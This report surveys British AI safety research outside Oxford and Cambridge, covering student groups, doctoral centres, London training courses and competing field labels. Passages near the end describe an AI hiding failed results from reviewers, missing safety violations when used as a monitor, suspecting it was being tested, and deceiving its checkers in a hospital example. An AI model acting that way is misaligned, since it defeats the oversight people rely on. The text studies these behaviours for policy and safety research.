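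AISI and the companies are not responsible for every departure, however. The frontier safety posts that King's and LSE advertised in early 2026 are all short-term. A postdoc who joins AISI when their funding ends might otherwise have left research altogether, and can still write papers with their old supervisor. In that case, the university lost them because it could not offer a permanent job.

The evidence is thin, but movement appears to take staff away from these universities more than it connects them. The sample includes no secondments and one return, by a professor whom UCL has had to share. AISI could have arranged secondments, since it advertised a post in 2024 as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. That is short enough for a university to keep a job open and for a doctoral student to manage with a temporary supervisor.

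Joint appointments could also be based outside London. AISI allows staff to work from government offices in several other cities, including Edinburgh and Bristol, where academics study frontier models. Davies already works at AISI while doing a doctorate at Oxford, but nobody at Edinburgh or Bristol appears to have a similar arrangement.

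## Student groups, doctoral centres and training programmes

Universities that lose researchers to AISI and the London companies need to replace them. If the field outside Oxford and Cambridge trains its own replacements, students who first meet AI safety in a university society should go on to doctorates at British universities, and some should later supervise students. The main alternative is that they take a short course in London and then a job there or abroad.

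### Student groups

BAISC at Bristol and NAISI at Nottingham are student-run AI safety groups that invite students to study technical research and policy. Durham AISI is an "AI Safety Initiative" and is not connected to the government institute. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh serves the surrounding area as well as the university. King's AI Reading Group meets online and covers safety among other subjects.

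| University | What the group runs | Academics or doctoral students named | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Core, technical and policy reading groups | None | None given |
| Nottingham | Technical and governance "fellowships" | None | Spring 2026 |
| Durham | Seminars, reading groups, talks, help with research | Two doctoral researchers | None given |
| Edinburgh | Weekly discussions, a "fellowship", talks | Many outside speakers | October 2025 |
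| King's | Online paper discussions | An organiser with addresses at King's and Imperial | August 2025 |

A "fellowship" here is a part-time course of reading and discussion, not a paid post. None of the groups gives a founding date, though the Edinburgh group was hosting talks by October 2022.

No dedicated AI safety student group at Imperial has an obvious current web page. In 2022 Imperial's effective altruism society, part of a movement that seeks to do the most good, ran a weekly AI safety reading group, mostly for master's and doctoral students. The King's group may serve some Imperial students.

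Student groups can be fragile. Edinburgh's hub hosted 15 talks between October 2022 and March 2024, with speakers including Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna. It lists none for the next 18 months, then four in three weeks in autumn 2025. A student group can easily stop when its organisers graduate, and Bristol's lists only one.

Durham has the closest links to research. One of its two doctoral researchers studies the internal workings of models and the other studies law. According to Durham AISI's *Our Programs*, the group advises students on dissertation topics and tells interested academics where they might find funding, whereas professors usually introduce students to a field. Bristol's student group names no academic, although Laurence Aitchison's frontier safety group is at the same university.

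The worldwide directory *In-person AI safety communities* rates Durham's group "very active", Edinburgh's "active", and Warwick AI, a student society about AI in general, "semi-active". These ratings need some caution because the directory also rates a group at Ohio State University as active, yet two organisers looking for universities without a group in July 2026 included Ohio State.

### Who supplies the courses

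Bristol and Nottingham base their technical sessions on the same two courses. One is the ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) curriculum, which teaches programmers in London to do safety research. The other is an alignment course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, mostly to newcomers. Edinburgh's fellowship also follows BlueDot's curriculum, and Nottingham uses BlueDot's governance course as well.

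Students at universities hundreds of miles apart therefore learn the same ideas and vocabulary, which helps meet the test of a shared problem and name. But they learn them from organisations outside their universities, so a student in Nottingham could finish the technical course without reading anything by a Nottingham academic.

The one small sign of contact between the groups is that the Bristol and Nottingham websites have the same introductory headings and nearly identical acknowledgements. One group probably copied the other, or both started from a common template. Bristol and Nottingham do not advertise joint events with each other, and neither do Durham and Edinburgh.

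The directory lists a Dutch network that aims to establish a national AI safety community, and Safe AI Germany, which supports research and recruitment across the country. Britain does not appear to have an equivalent. The European Network for AI Safety connects organisers across the continent, so a group in Durham can more easily find help abroad than from a British body.

Kairos is the main specialist supporter of university groups. Its Pathfinder fellowship gives group founders mentoring, money and other resources. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, July 2026) announced a Kairos-funded project to find students who could start new groups. All 36 of the project's priority universities are American. Chin said they had started with the United States because they had limited capacity and knew its university culture, but were moving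 towards working globally.

None of the British groups in the table mentions Kairos on its main public pages, so it is unclear how much of Kairos's support reaches them. Chin and Rodskog make a good case for giving these groups more support, citing a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. But the survey reached people who had stayed in the field, so it cannot measure what share of a group's members ever work in it.

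### Two doctoral centres

A doctoral centre admits a cohort of PhD students each year and trains them together, so they form ties that a student working alone with a supervisor might not. Two of the centres outside Oxford and Cambridge focus mainly on safety.

The Safe and Trusted AI centre (STAI CDT), shared by King's and Imperial, has trained doctoral students since 2019. When its members commented on the Bletchley summit, Elizabeth Black of King's was its director and Alessandra Russo of Imperial her deputy. The centre is one of the few lasting structures linking two of these universities, and the online reading group at King's suggests the contact extends to students.

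York's centre, SAINTS, has a narrower subject, the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems. A robot or vehicle that was safe when engineers approved it may later meet conditions they never tested, or change as it learns, so the argument for its safety needs new evidence throughout its working life. Students draw on law, philosophy and social science as well as engineering, and some will go on secondment to regulators or policymaking bodies, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*.

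UKRI announced SAINTS just before the summit as one of 12 AI doctoral centres sharing £117 million. An equal share would be nearly £10 million, far more than any charity is known to have given these universities for frontier safety. Ibrahim Habli, who also works on safety cases for frontier models, became its director. Some students could follow him into that subject, but the centre's stated theme is autonomous systems.

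The first SAINTS students started in the 2024/25 academic year. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so few of them will finish before 2028. The King's and Imperial centre is old enough to have graduates, and a list of their employers would be the best available evidence on whether British universities keep the people they train. Neither centre appears to have published this list or a count of students in each cohort.

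### Short courses at LISA

London's courses are much shorter. Most of them run at LISA, a shared workspace for AI safety that opened in September 2023. Fox and colleagues founded it partly because they saw good researchers leave training programmes and relevant PhDs without finding a job in the field. The courses it hosts now cover most of the steps from an initial interest in AI safety to a first research paper.

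ARENA comes early in that sequence. Its eighth course ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. An optional first week covered the basics, including building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. Participants then spent a week on interpretability, learning to find the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. In the third week they trained models using human feedback, and in the fourth they designed tests for dangerous abilities, partly with AISI's Inspect software. They finished with a project of their own.

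ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 26 people completed it. The last four courses with published reports had 110 participants in total. A single course has nearly three times as many people as the three clear frontier groups at King's, Bristol and York. But ARENA recruits internationally, and the 26 came from countries including India, Canada and Argentina.

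Charity pays for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA, nearly three times what the funder gave Paoletti and Simeone at King's.

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs, which is unrelated to the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research) offers more advanced training. Participants spend 13 weeks at LISA in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. They use the first week to judge which research projects are worth doing and the other 12 to write a paper. LASR Labs reports that half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

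LASR Labs pays a stipend of £11,000 and also covers food and travel. The stipend is equivalent to £44,000 a year, which is within the range that British universities pay postdocs, and applicants do not need a doctorate.

MATS offers the longest stay. Fellows work with a mentor for about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can then apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months. At first, fellows usually spent the extension in London, partly because foreign researchers could work independently in Britain for six months but could normally visit the United States for only three. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in the programme since late 2021.

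LISA also hosts Pivotal's nine-week research fellowship and runs the *Saturday AI Safety Studio* for mid-career professionals who want to try the field before leaving their jobs. The building is becoming crowded. Four of the 26 ARENA participants complained that noise and congestion made it hard to concentrate, although 21 gave full marks for the value of working there.

### How much the courses achieve

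LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni are now in the field. Both figures are self-reported and lack a comparison group. The programmes also choose people who are already likely to enter the field. One of ARENA's two main stated admission criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development.

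In ARENA's latest results, six of 26 participants finished the course with full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had secured them before it began. Six more were applying for jobs, and only two of those applications came about because of the course. ARENA deserves credit for reporting these details, which make its results look less impressive.

Rises in participants' ratings of their own skills may also be a poor measure of how much the teaching helped. Their average confidence in testing language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, the largest rise among the three main subjects, yet they thought they could have learned that week's material alone in 1.3 weeks. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, where their confidence rose by less.

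ARENA could get a better estimate of the course's effect by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 70% of participants and 60% of the near misses worked in AI safety a year later, the course could be credited with only about ten percentage points of the 70%. The eighth course alone had more than 500 unsuccessful applicants, so ARENA has many people to ask.

MATS published unusually frank results for the 36 people who took its extension in 2024. About five months later, it obtained information on 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three had no job. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. The job market has changed a lot since then, and 18 people are too few for precise percentages.

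A later survey reached 123 MATS alumni in 2025, and most of them worked in AI safety. Replying was voluntary, however. According to the analysis of the results, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the answers are best treated as an upper bound on what the programme achieves.

### Where the three routes meet

The clearest connection is the movement of people from universities to ARENA's courses in London. Twelve of the 26 people on its eighth course had a PhD or were working towards one, compared with seven of 29 on the previous course. ARENA says that many of the doctoral students and postdocs it selected wanted to leave academia for AI safety, including specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

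ARENA does not say which universities its participants came from, so the share from British universities is unknown. MATS and LASR Labs have international alumni, who can't be assumed to come from British universities either. Programmes in London can train many researchers while taking few from universities such as Bristol or Edinburgh.

Jazon Szabo has combined a British doctorate with the London courses. His PhD from King's is in pluralistic alignment, a frontier subject concerned with how AI systems should treat people whose values differ. He has also relied on three short programmes outside the university. He has completed LASR Labs and MATS, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists him as a fellow at ERA, a research programme in Cambridge.

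Student groups also send people towards these programmes. Durham's group helps its members apply to MATS, ERA and SPAR, a mentoring scheme that people can join remotely. Some members have taken part in MATS, and others have gone to Cambridge to study AI ethics. The group doesn't report anyone going on to a doctorate at another British university, but some may well have done so, since small student societies rarely keep track of their graduates. Student groups can also reach people who are already doing PhDs, as Durham's has with two doctoral researchers.

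People who join one London programme often go on to another. ARENA lists MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among its alumni's destinations, along with jobs at AISI and Apollo Research. A promising graduate can therefore spend a year or more learning to do research, with a stipend for much of it, without enrolling at a university.

Some people do return to universities. LASR Labs says that many of its alumni either still work with their supervisors or do safety research in PhD programmes, and it has often used supervisors from British universities. The programme is probably the best opportunity for academics at King's or Bristol to recruit a doctoral student who already has a paper. But the academic groups that MATS lists as examples of where its alumni have gone are all outside Britain, at Berkeley, New York University, Northeastern and Mila in Quebec.

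Speed helps explain the pattern. Chin and Rodskog say that the best students can go from a vague interest in AI safety to a full-time job in six to 12 months. A doctorate takes at least three years, while the models under study change every few months. That may seem too slow to someone who thinks the danger is close.

Universities cannot match that speed, and for frontier safety they have mostly left early training to programmes in London. York is the exception in the broader field. Its SAINTS centre has public funding, permanent academics to supervise students and a subject in which regulators need specialists, so it could keep bringing new researchers into the safety assurance community without LISA's help. The frontier groups have no comparable centre, which matters most for supervision. A graduate who goes from a student society to ARENA and then to AISI may become an excellent researcher,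 but a university would seldom let someone without a doctorate supervise doctoral students.

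## Security, trustworthiness and responsible AI as names for the work

Students at York learn to call their subject safety assurance, while those on London's courses call theirs alignment or AI safety. The two groups could still belong to one community if only the words differ, because Haas judges a community by its shared beliefs about a problem and shared rules of evidence.

### One mistake in a hospital

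Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to suggest drug doses from patients' records, and it recommends twice the safe dose of a blood thinner. Researchers working under five different labels would each have something to investigate.

| Label | What the researcher would study | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Whether the model misread the record, or had learned to give advice that looks good to a reviewer whether or not it is right | Evidence that the model pursues the hospital's aims, even when nobody is testing it |
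| AI security | Whether an attacker caused the error, for example by hiding instructions in a referral letter | The attack fails, even when the attacker knows about the defence |
| Trustworthy AI | Whether the doctor had good grounds for relying on the agent | The agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and its explanations expose its mistakes |
| Responsible AI | Which patients suffer most from the errors, and who is accountable for them | Fair treatment of patients, and a clear way for them to challenge a decision |
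| Safety assurance | How a wrong dose could get past every check on the ward | A sound argument that the remaining risk is acceptable in this hospital |

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. If 90% of patients are in one group and 10% are in another, an agent that makes errors for 0.5% of the first group and 5.5% of the second has an overall error rate of 1%. A researcher in trustworthy AI might be satisfied with that average, but a researcher in responsible AI would object that the smaller group faces 11 times the risk of the larger one.

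The researchers can also find faults in each other's evidence. Suppose the agent gets one dose in 100 wrong, and the pharmacist who checks its advice misses one wrong dose in 50. If the two failures are independent, one dose in 5,000 is wrong when it reaches a patient, and a safety engineer might accept that. But an agent that has learned to write convincing justifications for its mistakes might get one wrong dose in five past the pharmacist. One dose in 500 would then reach a patient wrong, although the agent is no less accurate.

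A frontier researcher who discovered this would have shown that the engineer's argument fails. The engineer would understand why at once, because safety engineers routinely check whether two safeguards could fail together. The two fields can therefore use each other's results, even though they would begin with different experiments.

### The case for safety engineering

In *AI Safety: Navigating the Expanding Landscape of Potential Harms* (2024), Ibrahim Habli and John McDermid of York considered how much of this their own profession should take on. They compared five possible scopes for AI safety by applying them to six scenarios.

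The traditional scope covers physical and psychological harm to people, and damage to property and the environment. It includes only one of the six scenarios, a self-driving car that misreads stop signs. The broadest scope covers all six, including racially biased sentencing and AI-generated content that undermines confidence in an election. Habli and McDermid think the traditional scope is too narrow and that the broadest might overwhelm the methods engineers have.

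They prefer a scope that still focuses on the traditional harms but includes their social causes. A health screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin falls within this scope, because a missed disease is a physical harm. So does a system that weakens trust in doctors' judgement. Biased sentencing is a doubtful case, since its link to physical or psychological harm is harder to establish. A responsible AI researcher could reasonably reply that an unjust prison sentence is serious whether or not anyone can establish that link.

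The best argument for York's approach is that it considers the people around a machine. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and by the time it predicted a crash, it was too late to avoid one automatically. American investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The operator could intervene, but people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it closely. Human oversight of AI agents faces the same problem, and safety engineers have long experience of it.

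None of the six scenarios involves a model that works against its operators' wishes. York's preferred scope would cover such a model if it hurt people, but the usual methods would suit it poorly. As Habli and McDermid explain, engineers have traditionally treated accidents as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. A model that hides its failures to earn a better score fits neither category, because nobody intends the harm but the model still defeats the checks.

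Habli and McDermid already want to combine the two sets of methods, with risk as the common idea. They leave open whether the result will be a wider kind of safety engineering or a new profession called AI safety.

### The programmes behind the labels

British governments have funded research under several of these labels in quick succession.

| Programme or institute | Start and public money | Universities | Recent status |
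|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | 2020, £33 million | Hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's; research nodes elsewhere, including York and Lancaster | Ended |
| Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) | 2023, £31 million | Led from Southampton; large projects led from Glasgow, Northumbria and Queen Mary in London | Active |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | 2024, £8.22 million at launch | Oxford and Queen's University Belfast | Active and inviting new collaborators |
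| Alan Turing Institute | Founded in 2015; £100 million over five years from 2024 | Founded by Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick | Active, with a growing emphasis on defence and security |

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme funded research on robots, vehicles and other machines that act without constant human control. Each of its nodes studied one subject, such as security at Lancaster or responsibility at York, where Habli led the work. The York node's full title, *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, contains three of the five labels.

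Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton directed the programme's hub and now runs RAi UK, so some of the funding for both "trustworthy" and "responsible" research has gone through organisations he has led. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 157 publications and 103 collaborations by August 2025, as well as contact with 108 universities, though contact can mean much less than joint research.

RAi UK is the closest thing to a national academic network under any of the five labels, and universities outside Oxford and Cambridge lead it. But it depends heavily on one funder. RAi UK estimates that its work has attracted at least £3 million in further funding, about a tenth of the original grant. Its projects also have little to do with frontier safety. One develops ways for the public to audit AI systems.

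The Laboratory for AI Security Research, by contrast, is meant to strengthen national security and defence while giving British companies a commercial advantage, according to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. Plexal, a London innovation company, leads the laboratory's work with industry. The Turing is to carry out research for the laboratory and to fund or organise work with other universities. Belfast is the only named university partner outside Oxford and Cambridge, so the laboratory has so far done little to create a visible network of universities beyond those two.

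The Turing's direction has also changed. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed it to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and linked its long-term funding to the change. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September. The Turing had supported work on health, the environment and AI ethics as well as defence, which made it a natural place for researchers working under different labels to meet. A narrower institute would still bring universities together, but mainly those whose research is useful to the security services.

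### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Kyle had already announced, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The original plans for the institute had included testing models for biased outputs, so the announcement reduced its remit as well as changing its name.

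The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that both safety and security were in scope when ministers set up the institute in 2023. The institute has since been renamed the UK AI Security Institute, but it still describes its field as "AI safety and security research".

Loss of control also stayed on the institute's agenda. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle cited the first *International AI Safety Report* and warned that danger might come from models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Five months after "safety" was dropped from its name, AISI increased public funding for alignment by opening the Alignment Project, its largest grant scheme.

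The most prominent British criticism came from outside the universities, from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. No survey of academics' views appears to exist, but their choices give some indication. Economists at LSE and computer scientists at King's accepted AISI funding for alignment research. The new remit removed a possible funder for fairness researchers. RAi UK's international advisers were still proposing links with "AI Safety Institutes" in October 2025.

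Over the following year, officials used "security" for dangers that involve no human attacker. In October 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, included AI systems that may evade human control among the possible future threats his service should consider. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Two months later, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2025) described gathering evidence on loss of control as part of AISI's role.

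AISI kept working on frontier safety under its new name, but the change marked a wider separation from responsible AI because ministers removed bias from the institute's work.

### The letter of November 2026

AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of loss of control, and he asked them to publish the letter on 30 November 2026 (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

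Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as writing that no known method makes a model consistently act as its developers intend. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI does more of the work while people become less able to check it, developers could build a dangerous system before anyone notices a problem.

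The letter also covered AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. The reasoning may have made bad conduct look justified. The result matters for any plan to use one AI system to supervise another.

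De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

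- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All five kinds of researcher would be useful here. Alignment research and York's knowledge of why human supervisors fail both address the first guardrail. Responsible AI researchers have studied openness and public confidence, safety engineers know how to examine a developer's claims, and AI security researchers work on keeping AI from bad actors. But Burnham's statement assigns the work on new international standards to AISI and does not mention universities.

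The speech also linked loss of control to ordinary security. It came days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that investigators suspected AI had enabled. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, a period that had fallen to under five months by February 2026. The government's £500 million in new Budget money covers both frontier testing and cyber defence. A university group that studies either subject now has a reason to describe its work as security.

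### Who benefits from frontier safety

Some responsible AI scholars think attention to loss of control is a mistake that benefits AI companies. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of powerful future AI distracts from harms companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Peta Masters of King's expressed a similar suspicion of developers after the Bletchley summit.

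The companies do have something to gain. If the main danger lies in future models that only a few firms can build, governments need those firms for advice and for access to the models. Expensive safety rules could also keep out smaller competitors. But a patient who receives worse care from a biased system needs help now, and research on that bias does not require an unreleased model. AISI's history fits this account fairly well, since the institute relies on companies' goodwill and has stopped working on bias.

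But an idea that suits companies can still be correct. The policies that frontier safety leads to are one test of whether it serves companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British regulation. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on safety claims, and a power to stop development or release. Filling those gaps would restrict companies. The report also has a chapter on digital rights, which shows that concern about frontier models need not exclude older concerns.

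Frontier researchers think the older fields miss the main danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Anyone who thinks the chance is even 5% has good reason to put loss of control ahead of biased screening software. Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, knows the technical work well, but his estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

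Safety engineers count failures, trustworthy AI researchers compare confidence with accuracy, and responsible AI researchers compare error rates between groups. All of them normally assume that a system behaves in use much as it does under test. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of runs that AISI was testing it, though this does not prove that it behaved differently as a result.

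The older fields can fairly reply that hospitals, police forces and employers already use AI, and that most of its failures there do not require a scheming model. Researchers who wait for alignment to be solved will not help these organisations. Frontier researchers also need the older fields' knowledge of institutions, because someone has to act when a test reveals a risk.

Of Haas's four points, the groups are closest on what governments should do. Many on each side favour openness and independent checks. They differ more about what causes the worst harm and what evidence would reveal it, and members of an epistemic community should agree on both.

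### Whether labels follow money

Different labels are weak evidence of different communities if researchers took those labels from their funders. Comparing earlier and later work by the same people helps to show whether their research changed or only their wording. Their research has changed if they study a new kind of system, ask a new question or collect new evidence.

| Group | Earlier work | Later work | What changed |
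|---|---|---|---|
| Ramchurn, Southampton | Trustworthy autonomous systems, from 2020 | Responsible AI, from 2023 | The name, and a wider range of AI systems and social questions |
| Habli and colleagues, York | Responsibility and ethics in autonomous systems, 2022–2023 | Safety cases for frontier AI, 2026 | The kind of system; the method is still a structured argument |
| Paoletti, King's | Predicting when systems with random behaviour will break safety requirements, 2023 | Detecting deception inside language models, 2025 | The kind of system and the question; the method still uses conformal prediction |
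| King's and Imperial doctoral centre | Safe and Trusted AI, from 2019 | Safe and Trusted AI | Not the name |

Southampton's change of label coincided most closely with new public money, but even there the old word remained in use. In 2025, RAi UK published a joint paper on "trustworthy" AI and another on tools for "assuring responsible AI". The people involved appear to treat the terms as overlapping.

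York and King's changed what they study as well as the words they use for it. A model that might deceive its monitor is a different problem from a machine with random faults, and Paoletti's charity grant gave him a reason to work on it at King's. Habli has said that outside demand led his centre at York towards frontier AI, so grants alone do not explain the change there. But both groups kept their existing methods, and they may still have more in common with other engineers and statisticians than with people who came to AI safety through a London course.

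Some changes are only in presentation. In their 2024 article, Habli and McDermid call York's doctoral centre, SAINTS, a centre "in AI Safety", but its full name, given in the references, refers to the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems. Both descriptions refer to the same planned cohort of 60 doctoral students. RAi UK's "Defence & Security" heading includes projects that examine the accountability of police who use AI. Counting that heading as AI security would group researchers who scrutinise the security services with researchers who work for them.

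Four cases are too few to show how common any of this is, and funders may also borrow words from researchers. A larger study could remove the labels from the summaries of every relevant EPSRC grant since 2018 and ask researchers to sort the projects by field. If they could not tell trustworthy AI from responsible AI, those two names would probably describe one community. Frontier safety would be easier to identify, since a project on whether a model behaves differently when tested is recognisable without a label.
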